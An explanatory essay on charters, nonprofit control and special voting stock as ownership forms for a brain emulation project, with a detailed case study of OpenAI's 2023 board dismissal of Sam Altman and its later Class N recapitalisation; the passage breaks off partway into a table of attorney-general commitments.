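# Trusts, nonprofit control and golden shares as ownership forms for a brain emulation project

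## What a brain emulation project would own and who might capture it

A whole brain emulation project would scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its cells and their connections, then run the model on computers so that the software behaved as that particular brain would. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Anyone who did could run many copies of a capable mind, and the ownership rules would determine who decides what the copies work on.

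Those rules make up the project's charter, the binding documents that set out who owns it, who appoints its directors and who may change the arrangement. No emulation project has yet tested a charter at scale, so the evidence about which charters remain effective comes from other companies, some controlled by a nonprofit or a trust and some subject to a government veto.

### From a brain to running copies

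*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines "emulation" more narrowly than "simulation". A simulation matches a brain's outputs, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes at a chosen level of physical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or say that it had none.

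The work has four steps. First, the project preserves a brain after death with chemicals that fix the tissue in place. Second, it scans the tissue. The established method cuts the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and images each one under an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue with a polymer until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, the junctions between neurons. Third, software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. This reconstruction produces a connectome, a complete wiring diagram. Fourth, programmers build a simulation. They give each neuron equations for its response to its inputs, tune the parameters and connect the model to a virtual or robotic body. The wiring diagram alone does not determine those parameters, so researchers also need recordings from living brains, and nobody has yet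 recorded even 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

The template is the stored scan and model of one person's brain, from which a computer can start any number of running copies. Such templates will probably come later than the first emulations. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects early models to pool data from many brains, so they would be generic and lack any one person's memories.

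A mature project would own or control scanners, templates, running copies, computing capacity and licences. Some of these are much easier to carry off than others. Scanners are bulky and few, so a creditor or a police force would know where to find them. Under *Scaling up connectomics*, the research charity Wellcome's plan for mapping the mouse brain, only a handful of centres in the world would image a whole one. A plan for a human connectome by Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research would use thousands of electron microscopes for five to ten years, according to Neurotech Futures' *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026).

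Whoever held a working template would no longer need the scanners. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, and a zettabyte is a million petabytes. Helmstaedter would delete the images after analysis and keep a wiring graph of a few dozen petabytes, tens of thousands of times less. A template would need more space than the graph because it must also hold the tuned parameters, but something of roughly that size could be moved from one data centre to another.

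A running copy of an emulation, so far as the law lets anyone own one, depends on computing capacity. Schons estimates that the simplest mouse simulation would take about 20 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI models, and the simplest human one about 20,000. The nearest attempt so far, at Fudan University in 2024, used 14,000 of them to run 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of natural speed, with wiring that the researchers extrapolated from an MRI scan of one author's brain. A young project would probably rent its processors, and their owner could then switch the copies off. The project also needs licences to use other people's methods and data, and it earns money by licensing its copies to customers.

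### Why the money would come from investors or states

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and no more than about 5,000 including neighbouring specialities. Researchers have complete connectomes of worms and fruit flies, but the largest synapse-level maps for mice and humans cover about a cubic millimetre.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short summary of the report, puts the cost of emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It also sets budget thresholds of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. These thresholds show how far prices must fall before a funder with that budget could pay, and are not cost estimates. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain 86 billion, so the budgets allow roughly $14 per neuron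 for the mouse and a little over $1 for the human. For rodents, proofreading alone now costs about $1,000 per neuron.

Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation, including the wiring map, will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human emulation will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human date 20 to 50 years later. Estimates can also fall quickly. By his account, Wellcome in 2023 put the proofreading of one mouse connectome at $7 billion to $21 billion; he now sees a path to the entire map for between $100 million and a few hundred million, provided that software does nearly all the proofreading. These figures are too unstable to rely on heavily, but even the hopeful ones for a human brain are in the billions, and Helmstaedter asks for $10 billion to $20 billion for the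 connectome alone.

Donors can fund the cheaper stages of this work. Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches research organisations, has put $400 million into a dozen of them since 2021, and the Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion over ten years to research, fellowships and investments. A single human emulation could cost several times as much as both sums combined. Investors can supply that much money, but they take shares in return and usually want votes or board seats too. States can also supply it, with conditions about security and national advantage. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* assigns the human project to a coalition of governments, philanthropy and industry on the scale of the Human Genome Project or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

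Governments already fund brain mapping. The cubic-millimetre map of mouse cortex came from a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and in 2023 the National Institutes of Health launched a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. One serious reason to doubt that investors or states must dominate is the possible growth of philanthropy. Neurotech Futures reports that the essayist Nan Ransohoff expects new fortunes to bring $37 billion to $100 billion a year into American philanthropy. A modest share of that would pay for a human project, but the figure is a forecast, and a donor who gives $20 billion has much the same leverage as an investor who puts in the same amount.

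### Who owns the existing efforts

Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, is the clearest example of an investor-funded emulation project. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, says that Eon raised a $3.5 million seed round led by the technology company Protocol Labs and aims to produce a complete mouse emulation within two years. If Schons's cost estimate for a mouse is right, Eon needs nearly 300 times its seed money. Each sale of new shares would be a chance to renegotiate who controls the company.

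In March 2026 Eon announced that it had put a fruit fly's brain into a simulated body, where it walked, groomed itself and fed. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result a real copy of a biological brain, as Nemitz (2026) reported in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*. Other researchers dispute the word "emulation". The Carboncopies Foundation argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) that pre-programmed routines in the virtual body produced the walking. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a University of Washington team that made a virtual fly walk with a worm's connectome. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more relevant to ownership. It presents the work as an integration of published brain models with a published body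 model. Eon's distinctive contribution was the link between them, and a rival could start from the same public parts.

The Carboncopies Foundation is a charity that promotes and conducts emulation research with donations and, by its own count, more than 150 volunteers. It has no shares for an investor to buy. It also has no hall of scanners or data centre, so its independence is no evidence about what would happen to a charity that owned these.

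A focused research organisation sits between a company and a charity. It is usually a nonprofit that gets $50 million to $100 million to reach set milestones in five to seven years. E11 Bio, which develops tools for mapping the mouse brain, is one example, and it publishes its data and tools. Another is Forest Neurotech, whose team helped to found Merge Labs, a company that launched in 2026 with $252 million in funding. Merge's staff and initial technical direction have roots in Forest. Convergent Research, one of Forest's funders, welcomed this, and the two continue as partners, so capture is the wrong word for it. But the case shows that a nonprofit's charter can restrict the use of its property without restricting where its staff take their knowledge.

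A university could also house such a project. In November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain, with money from the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the amount, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The model will learn from brain imaging too coarse to show single neurons, so it is a simulation in the sense above.

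Zanichelli and colleagues recommend both focused research organisations and specialised startups for the next phase. This recommendation deserves some caution because *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their report (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), discloses that co-author Philip Shiu holds equity in Eon, where he is head of engineering. Neurotech Futures, which praises the research organisations, produced its article in partnership with a project of Protocol Labs, Eon's lead investor.

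### How a company's rules divide power

A company is a legal person, so it owns the scanners and templates itself, and its shareholders own shares in it. Shares can carry economic rights (claims on profits and sale proceeds) and control rights (powers to elect or remove directors, veto decisions or change the charter). Most ordinary shares carry both, but a charter can separate them. Suppose an emulation company issues 40 voting shares to a nonprofit and 60 non-voting shares to investors, and every share has an equal claim on profit. The investors receive 60 per cent of every dividend, and the nonprofit elects the entire board.

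Shareholders with voting rights elect the board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and decides the largest matters, such as a sale of the company, and the chief executive runs the rest. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, courts take loyalty in an ordinary company to mean serving the shareholders' financial interest over time, though judges seldom overturn an honest and informed business decision.

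The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' returns, the interests of the people whom the company affects, and the public purpose in its charter. A director of an emulation company could refuse a lucrative contract on the ground that it would abuse the copies. The form protects directors who want to honour the purpose in this way, but it does little to compel the others. The shareholders still elect the directors, and under Delaware's statute only shareholders may sue over the balancing duty. In an unlisted company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. Neither the person whose brain became a template nor the public has this right.

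Nonprofits have no shareholders. In many, the directors choose their own successors, and in the United States a state's attorney general is mainly responsible for suing when a nonprofit violates its charitable purpose.

All these rules are in documents that somebody can amend. By default, a Delaware company can change its charter if the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. That vote could remove a clause that forbids running a copy without the donor's consent, or end the company's public benefit status. To make such changes harder, the charter can entrench certain clauses by requiring a larger majority, or the consent of a named party, to amend them. That party is often the guardian, the body meant to hold the project to its purpose, such as a nonprofit's board, a group of trustees, a foundation or a state shareholder. Entrenchment also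 makes flawed clauses harder, or even impossible, to fix.

### Capture by investors, executives and states

Capture happens when one party gains lasting control of the project and uses that control for the party's own ends, against the project's stated purpose. An investor who earns a large return within the charter has not captured the project, nor has a minister who wins a single argument.

The first risk is that investors capture an emulation company through its board, without having to break into anything. A fund might pay for the company's scanners in exchange for a majority of the board seats. The company's stated purpose might be medical research with the donors' consent, but if revenue disappointed, the fund's directors could use their majority to license the most productive template to a software firm, which could then run ten thousand copies of it as unpaid staff.

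A chief executive can capture the project without owning a share. He might have his own brain scanned early, as a demonstration, and then fill the engineering and security posts with copies of himself because they are cheap and already know the work. The board would still have the power to dismiss him, but it would have to rely on his copies to revoke his passwords and keep the machines running afterwards.

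A government could capture the project without acquiring any shares, because a state has powers that no charter confers. It might lend the project a national computing centre, later classify the templates as security assets, and order the directors to secretly run copies of a gifted cryptographer for its intelligence service. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could multiply trusted human thinking during the arrival of advanced AI, but in all three of these stories, whoever captures the project decides whose thinking counts as trusted.

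A charter that gave investors no votes would have stopped the fund from capturing the project, but not the chief executive, who had power because the staff depended on him, or the government, which used law and a loan of computers.

### Six questions for every case

Because control can pass in such different ways, a list of who owns which shares is not enough to judge a charter. Six questions cover what that list leaves out.

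1. Who appoints the guardian? Trustees whom the investors choose are unlikely to restrain the investors for long. A board that picks its own successors avoids that problem, but a determined faction can fill it with friends.
2. Who can remove it? A guardian who may lose the post next week bargains from weakness. One whom nobody can remove could become the captor.
3. Who can change the charter? What matters is the smallest set of people whose agreement would be enough to abolish the guardian or rewrite the purpose.
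4. Who supplies money, staff and computing? A guardian may hold every vote and still give way if the engineers threaten to leave or the owner of the data centre threatens to cut the power.
5. Who can enforce the purpose in court? It may be a shareholder, an attorney general or a person whom the founding documents name for the task. It may be nobody, in which case the purpose depends on goodwill.
6. What happened when the guardian said no? This is the only one of the six that the documents cannot answer. A guardian who refused something important and prevailed is evidence that a charter works, and one who refused and lost his seat is evidence that it does not. Where a guardian has never refused anything, an outsider cannot tell whether everyone respected the purpose or nobody tested it.

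## OpenAI in November 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses its chief executive and is reversed

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of a guardian opposing management on an important matter. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The investors had no vote on the decision. By the following Tuesday night, the directors had agreed to take him back, and all but one of those who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

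### How a charity came to control a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several other technology investors announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. They intended to put in $1 billion over time and to give away the code and patents. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes Altman's reasoning at the time that a nonprofit had no duty to shareholders and could do whatever it judged best. Musk left the board in 2018 and largely stopped funding the work, just as the remaining leaders discovered how much computing power advanced models needed.

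In 2019 they set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, underneath the charity. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a maximum return, and everything above that belonged to the charity. The first investors' cap was 100 times their money. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, and if the stake would otherwise have earned $1.5 billion, the charity took the other $500 million. Below the cap, an investor had the same interest in profit as an investor anywhere else. (OpenAI has since replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares, in the reorganisation of October 2025 that OpenAI's *Our structure* describes.)

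The cap limited economic rights, while separate provisions governed control. The charity's board controlled OpenAI LP, whose first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles rather than the company's founding document. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

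Microsoft became the largest investor. It put in $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by November 2023. Fan and Nguyen report that much of this was cloud computing instead of cash. In return, Microsoft got licences to OpenAI's technology and a right to as much as half of OpenAI's returns until it had recovered an agreed part of its investment. It took part in a joint safety board that reviewed new systems before release, but it had no seat on OpenAI's board and could not elect a director or block the dismissal of a chief executive. Its licences excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than humans. The charity's board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system.

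*Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, reports that under the bylaws only a majority of the directors could add or remove a director, and that the board answered to nobody else. The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. Three were founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside and held no equity. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. A majority was four, so the three outsiders needed a founder's vote to dismiss Altman.

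### The evidence the directors had

Sutskever supplied that vote. He explained why under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for abandoning its original purpose. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces parts of his testimony. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible until several directors left in quick succession and Altman's friends no longer had an obvious majority. When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo as a disappearing email. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions.

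Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her and did not check. He wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job at Y Combinator, a firm that funds startups, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked. He also accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, but later admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. The memo suggested that the directors talk to several employees, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the directors.

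The outside directors had their own complaints, which a jury heard in May 2026 when Musk's case came to trial. Toner testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). She also said that there was no single cause but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley told the court that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said in recorded testimony that he told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman disputed all of this and told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

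Four close colleagues gave similar accounts under oath, which is much better evidence than the memo. But their accounts are not independent, because Murati supplied much of Sutskever's material and Sutskever briefed the other directors. This is less of a problem for Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, because she was describing what the board itself had not been told.

### Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November the four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They also removed Brockman, who was not at the meeting, as chairman, but wanted him to stay as president. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no other reason and no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Fan and Nguyen report that Microsoft heard the news about a minute before the public did. Microsoft responded that it remained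 committed to Murati and her team, according to O'Brien (2023). Brockman resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three others had also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

By Saturday investors and employees were pressing the board to reverse its decision, and news reports claimed that it now wanted Altman and Brockman back. McCauley testified that the directors had heard that the two men were calling employees to say there had been an "evil coup". That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, in which Anthropic would take over the leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

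Sutskever also described a meeting at which the executives warned the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. The executives said its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent.

On Sunday 19 November the board replaced Murati, who had been campaigning for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, who held the post for two days. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article on the crisis, reports that Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. Neither of the two chief executives the board chose to replace Altman would defend his dismissal on the basis of the board's public explanation alone.

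On Monday 20 November Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research laboratory. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow the two men unless the directors reinstated both and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. They also asked for two new lead independent directors, naming Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the former congressman Will Hurd. Murati signed the letter, although she had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that she had also discussed Altman's removal with Sutskever "for a long time". Sutskever signed too, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

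Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without a seat on the board. Taylor became chairman of the board, the economist and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined it, and D'Angelo stayed. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left.

### Legal power and practical power

The dismissal appears to have been lawful. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. After conducting dozens of interviews and reviewing more than 30,000 documents, the lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development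 or the company's finances. The finding on Altman's conduct warrants caution because Taylor and Summers, who had commissioned the review, owed their seats to the reversal, and Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published. The finding that the old board had acted lawfully is more persuasive, since the new board had no obvious reason to want it.

Altman agrees that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but he said on a podcast that came up at the trial that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. California Insider reports that when OpenAI's own lawyer questioned him, he added the technical point that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Investors and employees never gained a vote, but they made the firing so hard to sustain that the directors used their own votes to reverse it.

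If the directors had refused, the charity would still have owned its models, code and name. If everyone who signed the letter had left, it would have had about 30 employees to run them. It would also have had to find new money, and it would have depended on Microsoft for computing power while Microsoft employed the people who had gone. On 18 November the news site Semafor, which Fan and Nguyen cite, reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that the partnership would continue, so any threat to withhold computing or cash would have been private, but the directors could see the dependence without one.

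Microsoft was well protected whether Altman returned to OpenAI or not. If OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft would have lost much of the value of its investment but gained nearly all of OpenAI's researchers, along with licences to the technology they had built. They would then have worked without a profit cap or a charity's board over them. The other investors had no such protection. A mass departure would have left them with claims on an almost empty company, and they had signed investment documents, with the warning in a purple box, accepting that they could lose everything for the sake of the mission. They therefore needed Altman back at OpenAI.

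Employees also had money at stake, because many were waiting to sell some of their equity to outside investors when the board acted. That deal closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more, nearly triple the valuation of ten months earlier, according to Fan and Nguyen's source. A job at Microsoft would have replaced a salary, but it would not have preserved the value of equity in a company that everyone had left. Republic World reports that Sutskever valued his own stake at about $7 billion in May 2026. He testified that he had not worried about losing it during the crisis.

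Altman stood to lose his position, though Microsoft had offered him another. He held no equity directly, but The Mendocino Voice reports that he had a small indirect interest through a Y Combinator fund, and that Musk's lawyer challenged him at the trial for failing to mention it to the Senate in 2023. He also personally controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. The board could dismiss him from OpenAI, but the fund was legally separate, and he kept control of it until 2024.

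The outside directors had no shares, but they did have other interests. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that Fan and Nguyen count as a competitor to OpenAI and that he describes as a collaborator. Toner was at risk of losing her seat. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate", discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Without Toner, the four votes against Altman would have become three. Sutskever called the dismissal rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience, but the directors also had a reason to hurry because they might soon have lost their majority.

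The mission was meant to benefit humanity, and nobody except the board represented humanity in the negotiations. A lawsuit by a state attorney general would have taken months, and the employees were threatening to leave within days.

### How the threat to leave worked

A company can replace one engineer who threatens to resign, but it can't easily replace almost everyone at once. As more employees join the threat, the rest have more reason to join too. Suppose an OpenAI researcher privately thought the directors were right. If her colleagues stayed, she could stay and support the board. But once 500 of the 700 employees had promised to leave, staying meant working at a company that could no longer do its research, with equity that might be worthless. She then had good reason to sign the letter, whatever she thought of Altman.

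Sutskever seems to have reasoned this way. He had written the case against Altman, but he told the jury that he signed the letter for Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. So the 670 signatures show how many people preferred Altman's return to a collapse, but they are poor evidence of how many thought the dismissal was wrong.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave far more credible. Without it, they would have had to find hundreds of separate jobs or raise money for a new company, and some would have waited to see who else left. Microsoft had enough computing power and had promised to hire them all, so they could expect to keep working together.

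The employees got only part of what they asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, Hurd did not get one, and Altman stayed off the board for almost four months and faced an investigation. The old directors could bargain for these terms because no new board could lawfully take office without their votes. Microsoft gained only a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

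### Why the dismissal failed

Many lawyers read the episode as a failure of the structure. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes Altman's return to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. Fan and Nguyen argue that the reversal left the board unable to act independently, and that fear of instability drove the backlash more than any view about safety. Fortune (2023) suggested during the crisis that the company's success might undo the structure, since it had attracted Microsoft's billions. On this reading, the charity had every vote that mattered but depended on Microsoft and the employees, so a better-run board would probably have lost too.

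Others think that the board had enough power and used it badly. The directors gave the public one vague reason. They had not interviewed the witnesses Sutskever suggested or warned Microsoft, and the interim chief executive they chose turned against them within two days. Sutskever expected the employees not to feel strongly either way, which suggests that nobody had found out what they thought. If the directors had published on Friday what Toner and McCauley later told the jury, some employees might have hesitated, and Shear would have had less reason to threaten resignation. But Murati and Sutskever, who knew the evidence best, both signed the letter. This weakens the explanation, because a fuller statement would have given the others roughly the same information those two already had.

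The employees said they had stopped a board that was incapable of overseeing OpenAI, and a fair amount of evidence supports them. The four directors, whom no outsider could remove, had relied on largely unchecked, second-hand claims, and within about two days they were discussing a merger with a competitor. Fan and Nguyen also doubt that McCauley and Toner were truly independent, because both had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often give great weight to the far future. A board that answers only to itself needs some check, and the employees were close enough to see what it was doing.

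But the employees were also enforcing a view of the mission that OpenAI's own documents contradict. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if investors received nothing. Brockman once explained that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world and did not require OpenAI to be the one to build it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him in arguing that OpenAI must put the public ahead of investors. Toner's remark about destroying the company was a disastrous way to keep its staff but a defensible reading of its purpose. The employees had a direct financial interest in the opposite reading, and nobody had appointed them to decide between the two.

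These explanations are partly compatible. The board prepared badly, and it also depended on people and machines it did not control. The dependence probably mattered more, because it explains why even Sutskever gave in. But his testimony is only one person's account, and other evidence could change that judgement.

Comparing when employees signed the letter with when they heard of Microsoft's offer would show how much the offer influenced them. If most had committed themselves before they knew of it, anger at the board explains their signing better than the offer does. Private messages from that weekend could distinguish employees who believed in Altman from those who feared the company would collapse, as could the signing rates of employees with little or no equity. Microsoft's internal records might show whether anyone there planned to withhold computing power or the unpaid part of the investment.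 The full WilmerHale findings would help establish whether the directors had a weak case or a strong one that they failed to make.

The best test would be another dismissal at a similar company, by a board that published its evidence on the first day and had a willing successor and a second computing supplier ready. If the staff still forced that board to reverse its decision, bad communication would no longer be a plausible explanation.

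## How OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control after 2024

The nonprofit kept all its legal powers after the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing most of them, but it dropped the plan five months later. Since October 2025 a special class of stock has let the nonprofit choose the company's whole board, although it holds about a quarter of the ordinary shares.

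### The plan to give up control

Under the plan of 27 December 2024, OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation and run the business alone. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would also hold ordinary shares, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and any votes attached to them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) estimates that stake at 9 to 19 per cent of the company.

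OpenAI needed money, and it said that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary equity and "less structural bespokeness", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. In October 2024, investors had put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted within two years. If the nonprofit board had refused any conversion, the company would have owed that sum.

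Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review in October 2024 after early reports of the proposed conversion. Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also examined the proposal. In March 2025 a federal judge refused Musk's request to block the conversion. In April former employees and outside experts published an open letter through Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring. They argued that the nonprofit's control was so central to its charitable purpose that its directors would breach their duty to the public by giving up that control.

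On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Taylor, the chairman, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the decision to the "prompting" of the two officials. By both accounts, much of the pressure to keep the nonprofit in control came from outside its board.

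In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain still objected, pointing out that the directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to put its mission first unless its founding documents add that duty. OpenAI (2025) replied to objections of this kind in a letter to Bonta, saying that many of the critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The final terms nevertheless included the duty the critics wanted, but only for decisions about safety and security.

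OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received a 26 per cent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. In exchange it received a warrant, which gives it additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, that rise would value OpenAI at more than $5 trillion.

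The Foundation's board also lost its sole power to declare that OpenAI had built AGI. An independent panel must now verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights to OpenAI's products through 2032, even after AGI, according to Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

### How the Class N stock works

The Foundation's ordinary shares in OpenAI Group give it 26 per cent of the economic rights. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which only the Foundation holds. The terms appear in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that California Attorney General Bonta's office signed with OpenAI before the recapitalisation.

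Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. If the Foundation wanted a new chair for the company, its board would vote to remove the old one and appoint a successor, without calling a shareholders' meeting. Microsoft's 27 per cent stake would give it no say in the appointment.

Class N stock also gives the Foundation vetoes. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, amend its governance guidelines, agree to a takeover or sell a material part of its assets. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N stock or to change its founding documents in ways that single out the Class N holder for harm. It also needs the Foundation's consent to create other stock that votes on directors, although the memorandum exempts some Class B shares, such as those issued to pay for acquisitions.

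These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock, which only the Foundation's board can choose to give up. The Foundation could therefore sell all $130 billion of its ordinary shares and still appoint every director.

Control that depends on a percentage is much easier to lose. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a nonprofit with most of the ordinary shares would be in charge "at least for a while". If the nonprofit held 51 of 100 voting shares and the company sold 50 new ones to investors, its share of the votes would fall to 34 per cent. Dorff thought a separate class of shares with the right to elect most of the board would be more stable. OpenAI's Class N shares go further and carry the right to appoint the whole board. With ordinary shares alone, the Foundation would have fewer votes than Microsoft.

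Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share has one vote, the Foundation's 26 per cent makes it difficult to remove a director the Foundation supports, because about 90 per cent of the remaining votes would be needed. If the Foundation sold its ordinary shares, it would keep its right to appoint directors, but the other shareholders could remove them with two-thirds of all votes. Investors could punish a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

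The same stock also protects the people who already run the Foundation, because it keeps out well-meaning buyers as well as hostile ones. In February 2025 OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover by Musk, according to *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025).

Other provisions govern the safety of particular models. The company's certificate requires its directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings only as an observer.

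Under the memorandum, the committee's approval right over the company rests on a contract between the company and the Foundation. The right is less secure than the power to appoint directors because the two parties can agree to amend the contract. The attorney general must receive the contract and any material amendment, but the public has not seen the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026) says OpenAI has never explained what counts as "safety and security", and asks whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. If a decision is not a matter of "safety and security", the directors may weigh the mission against profit, as in any public benefit corporation.

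### What the attorneys general can enforce

Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the recapitalisation in return for about 20 commitments, most of them common to both states. The table lists the main commitments and their status as Not For Private Gain described it in September 2026, updated for an appointment to the Foundation's board later that month.

| Commitment | Who checks it | Position in September 2026 |
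|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Attorneys general, who get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to weaken this right | In force |
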